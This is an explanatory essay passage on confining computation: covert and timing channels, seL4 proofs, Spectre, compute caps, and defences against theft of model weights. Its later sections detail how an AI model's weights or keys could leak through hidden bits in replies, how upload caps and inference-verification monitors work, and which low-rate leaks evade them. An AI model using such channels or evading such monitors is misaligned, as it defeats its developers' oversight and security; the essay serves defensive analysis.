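The program could write the data into a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. A charge of $40.71 would give away the PIN 4071. If only one program can use a file at a time, the program can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program can read the signal by repeatedly trying to open the same file. The program can also alternate between heavy and light work so that the owner's program can detect when the computer slows down. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code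 will get the information through, however slight the slowdown.

Lampson divided these routes into storage, such as files; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and *covert channels*, such as the load on the computer, which nobody intended to carry information. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and call covert channels that depend on speed *timing channels*.

Cutting the program off from all others would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed that a confined program call only programs that are trusted or confined themselves. Such trust can be misplaced, as OpenAI's was in its package service. The customer could fix the bill in advance, and the operating system could hold the program to an agreed pace. But people can block only the channels they know about, and Lampson doubted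 there was a rigorous way to find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

### How much leakage is acceptable?

In the Orange Book, its standard for judging computer security, the US Department of Defense (1985) accepted that some leakage would remain, because covert channels are often built deep into a system's design and narrowing them can slow the system for everyone. It called a covert channel high-bandwidth above 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but wanted systems to be able to record the use of any that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

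These thresholds make sense for protecting a large archive, but they do little to protect a short secret. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes just over four minutes to leak. The US government's standard cipher in 1985 used 56-bit keys, which would leak in under a minute.

### What the seL4 proof covers

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published *seL4*, which presents what they believed was the first complete, computer-checked proof that a general-purpose kernel controls the flow of information. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control over the machine. The seL4 kernel is small, with 8,830 lines of C code. It can divide programs into partitions and enforce a policy on which partitions may send information to which others.

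They proved a form of noninterference. After each step, a partition's contents can depend only on its own earlier contents, the scheduler that decides which partition runs, and the partition that was running, if the policy lets that partition send to it. They assumed that all the programs are malicious, work together and know the code of the whole system, so the result doesn't depend on any program's disposition.

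The isolation proof for the seL4 kernel depends on the machine. Murray and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, 450 lines of low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, all work correctly. They also required anyone relying on the proof to switch off features such as devices' direct access to memory. The seL4 Foundation now reports an isolation proof for 64-bit Arm processors too. Sillitoe reports in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026) that the start-up code was still unverified in July of that year.

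Working on the proof revealed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. A program that gives up its reference can therefore learn something about another partition, because what happens next depends on whether that partition still has a reference. An earlier proof had shown that the code matched its specification, but the specification allowed this leak. The team closed it by requiring a spare reference that no program can delete.

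A proof can only reveal channels that exist in its model of the machine. Murray and colleagues give the example of someone adapting the seL4 kernel to a processor with extra storage that the kernel never reads. If the kernel failed to clear this storage when switching between partitions, a program in one partition could leave messages there for a program in another, and the proof might still hold.

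The model also left out hardware timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 verification does not represent time, so it can't support any claim about timing channels. Murray and colleagues knew of several such channels. In one, a program could delay the next program by making a request to the kernel just before its own turn ended. They argued that nobody could fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that the best option was to reduce their capacity to a level that suited each use.

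### Programs that share a cache

Processors keep recently used data in *caches*, small memories that are much faster than main memory. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor. One fills the cache with its own data, waits for the other to run, then times how long it takes to read its data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, even though neither program has read the other's memory.

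Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, sent 395 bits per second through the cache between two programs on seL4. They had given the programs separate parts of the cache, but both still used the same copy of the kernel. The sender made different requests to the kernel, and the receiver could tell them apart by the traces they left in the cache.

One remedy gives each partition its own copy of the kernel and its own share of the larger caches. Whenever the system switches between partitions, the kernel also clears the smaller caches and then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the time spent clearing them doesn't leak information.

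This cut the leak from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits per two-millisecond round. The researchers treat anything below a thousandth of a bit as negligible, but 0.0006 bits per round is 0.3 bits per second. If that leak is real, a 256-bit key could get out in about 14 minutes. Another channel, on an Intel processor, fell from 2.7 bits per use to 0.05 but stayed open. The researchers attribute this to a component that predicts which data a program will need next, and they call for hardware that gives the operating system better control over such hidden state.

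Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) proved in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that this kind of protection works if the hardware can be partitioned and reset as required and the kernel touches only the memory it is supposed to. While preparing the proof, they found that one of the earlier countermeasures, loading shared kernel data into the cache at every switch, did not reliably put the cache into a known state. On a research processor with the necessary hardware support, they measured a channel that fell from 0.0096 bits to 0.0001 with the protection, which was no more than sampling noise. Their result covers a single processor core and partitions that never communicate.

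Hardware support for preventing timing channels now extends to more complex processors. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, report full protection on one such processor, with a slowdown of only 1.0 per cent. *Granite* (2026) links proofs about the timing of digital circuits to the level at which programmers write instructions. But *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the group behind time protection found some channels impossible to close on the Intel and Arm processors it tested, because those processors could not reset some of their internal state.

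The full proof for seL4 is also unfinished. The researchers' original plan caused more than 685 breakages in the kernel's existing proofs, according to the slides for Sison's September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026). They have since changed their approach.

### Below the instruction set

In January 2018, researchers announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected a large share of the world's computers. Both exploited a gap between what a processor's *instruction set* specifies and how the processor works. The instruction set defines what each instruction does but generally not how long it takes.

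Suppose a program checks that a requested item is on a list before reading it. Under the rules of the instruction set, the program never reads past the end of the list. But the processor may predict that the check will succeed and run the next instructions before it finishes, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes a wrong prediction. The processor then reads a secret byte beyond the list and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load. It discards the results, but the data from the chosen place stays in the cache. The attacker times a load from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

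In the Meltdown attack, a program tried to read the kernel's memory directly. The affected processors enforced the rule against this only after they had run later instructions using the forbidden data, which left a trace in the cache.

In both attacks, the processor's official results were correct, so a security claim about them could be true while the secret leaked through memory read times. Buckley and colleagues note that Spectre uses pieces of innocent code to leak data. Someone who examined the program's purpose, or even checked every instruction against the official definition, would have found nothing wrong. Time protection lets a processor run ahead but can stop the traces this leaves from reaching another partition.

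### A radio that nobody designed

Experts on processors found Spectre and Meltdown, but an automated search can find an unlisted channel without any expertise. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A program connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of electronic switches, tested each circuit in hardware, and made new ones by combining and altering those that scored best. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

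Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits didn't oscillate steadily but scored well because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond test for this to work.

Other circuits also relied on things the designers had not meant them to use. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The designers had supplied transistors as the building blocks, but the score depended only on the output, so the search could use anything that affected the output.

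The experiment is limited evidence about AI systems. The radio brought information in and sent none out, and the search could rewire its own circuit, which a language model running on an ordinary server cannot do. The designers also weren't trying to keep radio signals out. But the experiment counts against the argument that a system can't use a channel because nobody told it the channel exists.

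### How much information does the harm require?

Ordinary software can also affect a computer's surroundings through heat, power use, electromagnetic emissions and sound. Buckley and colleagues mention these as possible channels but leave them out of their proof because using them generally requires being near the machine. Published transmission rates from computers with no network connection range from a few bits per hour for heat to around a thousand bits per second for some electromagnetic signals. In these experiments, researchers typically controlled the computer's software and put a receiver nearby, so the rates reflect favourable conditions.

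Whether such a leak matters depends on how much information has to pass through it. At 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit key gets out in about a quarter of a second. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so it would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years.

| Leak, in bits per second | 256-bit key | One megabyte (a long novel) | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.5 years | 2.5 million years |
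| 1 | 4 minutes | 3 months | 250,000 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 2.2 hours | 250 years |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the only leak from its computer carries 1,000 bits per second, its developer can rule out the model sending all its weights through that leak within a decade. The developer can't rule out its sending a key. "The leak is small" is therefore not enough to support a claim that a harm is impossible. The claim should state the smallest number of bits the harm requires, N, and show that

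C × T < N,

where C is the leak's capacity in bits per second and T is how long it stays open. There should be a wide margin, because capacity is an average and an unlikely event could reveal more.

Designers can often reduce the time a key is in use (T) more easily than the rate at which a channel leaks it (C). If they replace a 256-bit key every minute, a leak of 1 bit per second reveals at most about 60 bits of each key and leaves at least about 196 unknown.

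C is easy to underestimate because a measurement shows only the rate that one method of sending achieved. Ge and colleagues say that a more complicated code could have sent more than their 395 bits per second. Ruling out a harm requires an upper limit on the rate of every possible method.

It is easy to overestimate N, the number of bits that must leak. If an encrypted copy of the model's weights is already on an outside server, only the 256-bit key has to leak to release them, which takes about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits per second. Someone who can test a trillion keys needs only about 216 of those bits.

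## What do caps on compute rule out, and for how long?

An encrypted copy of a model's weights contains all the weights in scrambled form. Unless the cipher has perfect secrecy, anyone with a copy can in principle recover them without being given the key, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

RSA encryption is an even clearer case, because the public information determines the secret. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them private and publishes their product. Anyone who finds the two primes can compute the private key. This is easy with small numbers, and a person could work out by hand that 3233 is 61 × 53. Unlike a random PIN that a system has never seen, an RSA private key can be computed from public information, given enough time and computing power.

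### Trying every key

A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

In ten years, the same machine would try about 2⁸⁸ keys, which gives it roughly one chance in a trillion of finding the right one. The owner therefore has a margin of 40 bits. If the machine's speed doubled every year, it would take about 40 years to become fast enough to try every key within a decade.

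All this assumes that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. If someone found an attack that took 2⁹⁰ steps, the machine would need 39 years, and if the attack took 2⁶⁴ steps, it would need 18 seconds. Grover's algorithm for quantum computers needs only 2⁶⁴ steps in theory, but they have to run one after another. At a billion steps a second, they would take nearly 600 years, and nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run them.

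RSA keys have to be much longer than 128 bits because better methods than trial and error already exist. Attacking an 862-bit RSA key by testing possible primes would mean searching through more than 10¹²⁷ of them. The best public method, the number field sieve, avoids nearly all that work. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security of such a key at 74 bits, a search the imaginary machine would finish in about five hours.

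### Two records in sixteen days

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of numbers for people to factor, and cryptographers use the results to decide how long keys should be. In 2020, a French and American team factored an 829-bit number. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the computation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

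The 2020 factoring record stood for six and a half years. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes a member of the 2020 team as saying that the next number on the list, RSA-260, should cost about three times as much to factor. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored that 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. Cognition's Devin agents helped to adapt the software to graphics processors (GPUs) and tune it. The main calculation took about two weeks and some $414,000 worth of computing. Lu estimates that its most expensive stage cost a tenth of what it would have before.

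On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Weis said that many organisations with large collections of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys.

None of this required new mathematics. Estimates of the compute a calculation needs depend on how well people have programmed it as well as on the algorithm, and AI agents turned out to be good at improving the programming. Current practice calls for keys of at least 2048 bits, which still have a wide safety margin. By the usual estimates, factoring one takes about 2¹¹² operations, against 2⁸⁰ for a 1024-bit key. Closing that gap would take nearly ten more tenfold reductions like Lu's.

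### Forging a signature without the key

People also use RSA to sign messages, and they usually assumed that forging a signature was as hard as factoring the public key. In September 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published an attack that forges signatures without factoring the public key or recovering the private key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the work as 2⁶⁵ operations for a 1024-bit key and 2⁹⁰ for a 2048-bit key. If each operation took as long as one guess, the time the imaginary machine needs for the longer key would fall from about 165 million years to 39 years.

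The attacker sends a great many numbers to a service that applies the private key to them, then uses the replies to forge signatures offline. According to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the researchers carried out the attack on a 1024-bit key with about 1,380 core-years of computing, and estimated that factoring the key would have taken 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. They wrote the code by hand and used no GPUs. By these figures, the attack took several hundred times less computing than factoring would have. The exponents suggest a factor of about 33,000, so they are only a rough guide to the computing required.

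Most common uses of RSA pad each message into a fixed format before signing it, so an attacker can't use them to get unpadded numbers signed. When the key's owner refuses to sign unpadded numbers, an attack takes more compute, so in this case a restriction on access protects a limit on compute.

The attack also shows that "nobody can factor this number" and "nobody can forge this company's signature" are different claims, although people had treated them as one. The company needs to know that nobody can forge its signature, and the first claim supports this only if no other way of forging a signature takes less compute than factoring.

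### What nobody has proved

Computer scientists call a problem *polynomial-time* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a filled-in Sudoku. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

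If P and NP are equal, a polynomial-time method for factoring exists, because proposed factors can be checked quickly by multiplying them. The method might still be too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former government cryptographer quoted in Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), says that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". A proof that P and NP differ would not show that factoring is hard, since factoring could be easy even if the hardest problems in NP are not.

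Some calculations have been proved hard. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a sum of products computed from a square table of numbers. No method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. This result doesn't show that encryption keys are safe, because everyday encryption relies on other problems.

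Quantum computers would break RSA, so governments are moving to encryption based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods once the keys are big enough. For keys of realistic size, the algorithm is much slower than existing methods, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Reviewers told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even so, Anthropic is now less confident in the long-term security of the structured lattices behind two new encryption standards.

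Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, but did not describe the discoveries. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". By 4 December, Google and Mozilla were dropping a widely used standard called P-256 from their browsers, though CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* found no sign that anyone could break it in practice.

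The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they become able to. A hospital record that must stay private for 30 years therefore needs a cipher that will withstand the algorithms and machines of 2056, which is much harder to guarantee than security against those of today.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Kambhampati argues that such a model can't run an open-ended search before producing a single token, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a similar limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that a *threshold circuit* of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a threshold. The depth is the length of the longest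 path from an input to the output. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the number of calculations that can build on one another stays the same.

Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they grow. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, a transformer answering in one pass can't solve every system of linear equations exactly or solve every planning problem. This result assumes that the model's internal numbers have limited precision, and it doesn't cover small inputs.

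The limit changes when the model writes intermediate steps and reads them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limit depends on the number of steps for an input of *n* tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what threshold circuits of fixed depth can |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
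| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, and more |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The gains in the last two rows assume a slightly generalised transformer. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a trained model loses its written steps. The researchers had small transformers combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects into one, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. Models that wrote out the running result were right at every length, but when the researchers erased these written steps, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Models trained to answer immediately succeeded on short sequences but failed on long ones, and adding layers raised the length at which they failed. On two sets of mathematics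 problems, erasing the written steps lowered the accuracy of larger open models by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

This claim about architecture can support a rule-out, because the architecture limits how much computation one pass can contain, however the developers train the model. If the conjectures hold, an operator can conclude that a model won't reliably solve a long enough problem of the right kind without writing anything down. The operator may not be able to understand what the model writes, though, since He and colleagues' theorems don't require the steps to be intelligible. The restriction also has to cover the whole conversation, because a user who pastes each answer into the next question gives the model another pass every time.

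### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Governments have taken an interest in training computation, which is easier to measure than a model's abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that total in about a month. Larger runs are allowed but trigger extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

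As a reason for ruling out a behaviour, the claim would be that a model trained with less computation isn't capable enough to do it. That depends on how much capability an operation buys, and researchers keep increasing it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* months a training run of *C* operations achieves what would once have taken

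*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*).

The table gives the factor by which a fixed cap loosens.

| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 | 28 | 776 |
| 8 months | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 14 months | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The Act entered into force in August 2024. If the 8-month trend has continued, a run of 10²⁵ operations in December 2026 can achieve what would have taken about 11 times as many operations then, with a plausible range of 4 to nearly 50 times. The European Commission can change the threshold, but to keep its original meaning it would by now have had to lower it to about 9 × 10²³. The ten thousand chips could perform that many operations in under three days, so the rule would cover many more developers.

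These figures are based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or slower. The trend may also have changed since 2023. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* describes an OpenAI proof from November 2026 about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which takes up most of the work in training. The proof shows that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n*^2.25 with the best possible method, compared with *n*³ with the schoolbook method. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would be a thousandfold saving if overheads were ignored, but such methods often have overheads large enough to cancel the gain.

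A cap on training compute also doesn't limit the compute a model uses once it is running. Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that one with a tenth of the training could play equally well by doing about 15 times as much calculation per move. If language models allowed a similar exchange, it would loosen the cap by another factor of ten, though this will vary a great deal from task to task. At the 8-month rate, algorithmic progress takes 27 months to do the same. For tasks where a program can check the answer, repeated attempts may be enough. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

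A training cap can still delay a capability, and a delay of a few years may be valuable. But the cap's margin is far smaller than the 40-bit margin of a 128-bit key, and nobody knows in advance how much computation a given capability requires.

### Walls built from hard problems

Some people would go further and make computational hardness the main defence against AI. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from an investment firm, argues that people who want to confine AI should build the obstacles from problems that no solver, however clever, can handle efficiently. It also argues that AI systems will run into such problems anyway because they are so common. The essay concedes that nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

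The first half of this is sound engineering advice, subject to the doubts about which problems are really hard, but the second half seems much weaker to me. A hard problem is usually one that no known method solves exactly in every large case, but a system may need only a good answer to the case it faces. Delivery companies plan routes every day, even though finding the shortest route through many cities is one of the essay's examples of a hard problem. Planning is hard in the same sense, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues gave it.

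A hard problem confines a system only if the system can't do harm without solving it. Cryptographers arrange this by generating keys at random so that almost every case is hard. For example, a developer could build a server that runs only commands signed with a key stored elsewhere. An AI system without the key would then have to forge a signature, steal the key or find a flaw in the program that checks signatures, and the hardness of the problem protects only against forgery. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results recommend combining schemes that use different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly.

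## How much can pass through millions of small interactions?

A popular AI model writes millions of replies a day, so a leak or a bias too small to matter in any one reply can still matter in total. If *n* interactions can each carry at most *b* bits, their *aggregate capacity* is

*n* × *b*.

Suppose a model writes ten billion replies a day and each one carries one hidden bit. A terabyte, about the size of a large model's weights, is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the replies could leak a copy of the weights in 800 days.

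That is an upper limit, and the real total may be far lower. The replies go to people all over the world, and somebody would have to collect them. A person who saw one reply in a thousand would need at least 800,000 days, or about 2,200 years, to put the terabyte together. The pieces also have to differ, since sending the same bit a billion times conveys only one bit. Replies can influence people without anyone collecting them, however. A model that nudges ten million readers towards a candidate can change the vote, but the nudges add up only if they favour the same candidate.

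### Keeping the weights in the building

A model's weights are much harder to steal through a slow channel than an encryption key, because they are so large. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) therefore proposed capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers running a model. If less data can leave than the weights contain, an attacker can't get a full copy out over the network, even after taking over every server. Enforcing the cap only requires counting bits, which is much easier than recognising a clever attack.

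The cap still has to let replies to customers through. Greenblatt tested this by imagining a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for everyone on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens at 100,000 tokens a book. He hoped to compress them to 0.1 bits each by keeping a weaker, less valuable model outside the data centre and sending only what that model would not have predicted. The books would then take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, compression got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked out of reach without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights, so a cap that let them all through would be high enough to let out a full copy of the weights.

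Greenblatt gave an upload cap about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply stopping every theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. A later note on his post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, calls the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models. The risk also depends on the number of users. A commenter on the post calculated that leaking a 0.64-terabyte model at 128 bytes per session would take more than 40 years with 10 million sessions a month, but about five months with a billion.

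Anthropic introduced a related defence in May 2025, which *Activating ASL3 protections* calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. They are meant to make a theft slow enough to catch, whereas Greenblatt's cap would work even if nobody noticed the attack. Anthropic expected the limits to become tight enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would struggle to finish stealing the weights unnoticed.

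How much time a limit buys depends on how much legitimate text has to fit under it. Roy Rinberg's *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. An attacker who used the whole allowance would therefore have the weights in a day. Compressing the replies allows a lower limit:

| What leaves the data centre | Size relative to the full text | Time for a terabyte to leave |
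|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 1 day |
| Text compressed by a language model adapted to the subject | 0.10 | 10 days |
| A shortened answer, then compressed (maths and programming) | 0.03 | 33 days |
| Answers to ten yes-or-no questions, where this works | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 8 months to 4.6 years |

In the last method, a small model outside the data centre attempts a problem, generates ten yes-or-no questions and revises its solution using the large model's answers. Only the answers, 10 bits in total, have to leave the data centre, because the large model's servers can run a copy of the small model to generate the same questions. The method closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Rinberg says the method is not ready for production, because customers need every reply to be good.

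### Checking the replies

Another defence looks for replies that the model would not have written. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*. A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens, so a different token suggests someone has tampered with the server.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimated that this kind of check would leave an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity on one 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

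Honest servers produce mismatches too, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest replies, depending on the model. When they used the 2025 check to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, nearly all honest traffic triggered the alarm.

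Their own monitor adds up weak evidence over many replies. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a stake that depends only on earlier replies. On honest traffic the factor averages at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The monitor keeps several such scores, for mismatches of increasing severity, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs, if the traffic still resembles the traffic used to set it up.

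The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Some attackers who knew them and leaked no more than a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 replies in the test. The researchers think such low rates could make stealing the weights too slow, but would still let a small secret out.

These checks cannot catch a leak that comes from the model itself. If training has led a model to hide information in its replies, the trusted copy will write the same replies. Rinberg and colleagues say their defence doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. A cap on uploads does cover this case, because it limits how many bits leave, regardless of how they were chosen.

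### Sixteen million exchanges

People can also copy much of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

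That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, and each exchange could look innocent. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary customer could easily match. A limit per account low enough to stop the campaign would have inconvenienced many honest users.

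A cap based on the size of the weights would not have helped either. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers came to roughly 64 gigabytes of text, far less than a terabyte. The distillers already had capable models and needed only good examples of tasks those models did badly. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but passing on selected skills evidently takes far fewer bits than the weights contain.

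How much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI is in dispute. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies, including the four that Anthropic had named, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy.

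A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

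The companies now try to reduce what each exchange gives away as well as the number of exchanges. They concentrate on protecting a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, which is especially valuable as training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. To make up for that, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many exchanges, which would cost more and be easier to notice. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company, quoted in unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026),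 estimates that getting useful data may now take ten attempts instead of one.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would get worse answers with no way to know. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but even that rate could affect a lot of people when an assistant is widely used.

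### What harmless answers give away

Many answers that are harmless on their own can also combine to expose a single private fact. Suppose a hospital's assistant never discusses individual patients but will count them. If it reports that 412 patients have diabetes, and that 411 patients other than Mr Jones do, it has revealed that Mr Jones has diabetes. An obvious remedy is to add a small random error to each count.

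In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in a database's answers are not enough to keep its contents secret. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit for each of *N* people. Someone can ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1, and every answer is within *E* of the truth. The questioner then finds any list of *N* bits that agrees with all the answers to within *E*.

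If this list wrongly marks *m* people as 1, their total is *m* according to the list, but the true total is 0. Both numbers lie within *E* of the same answer, so *m* is at most 2*E*. The same argument applies to the people wrongly marked as 0, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people altogether. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 50, the questioner would get at least 9,800 diagnoses right.

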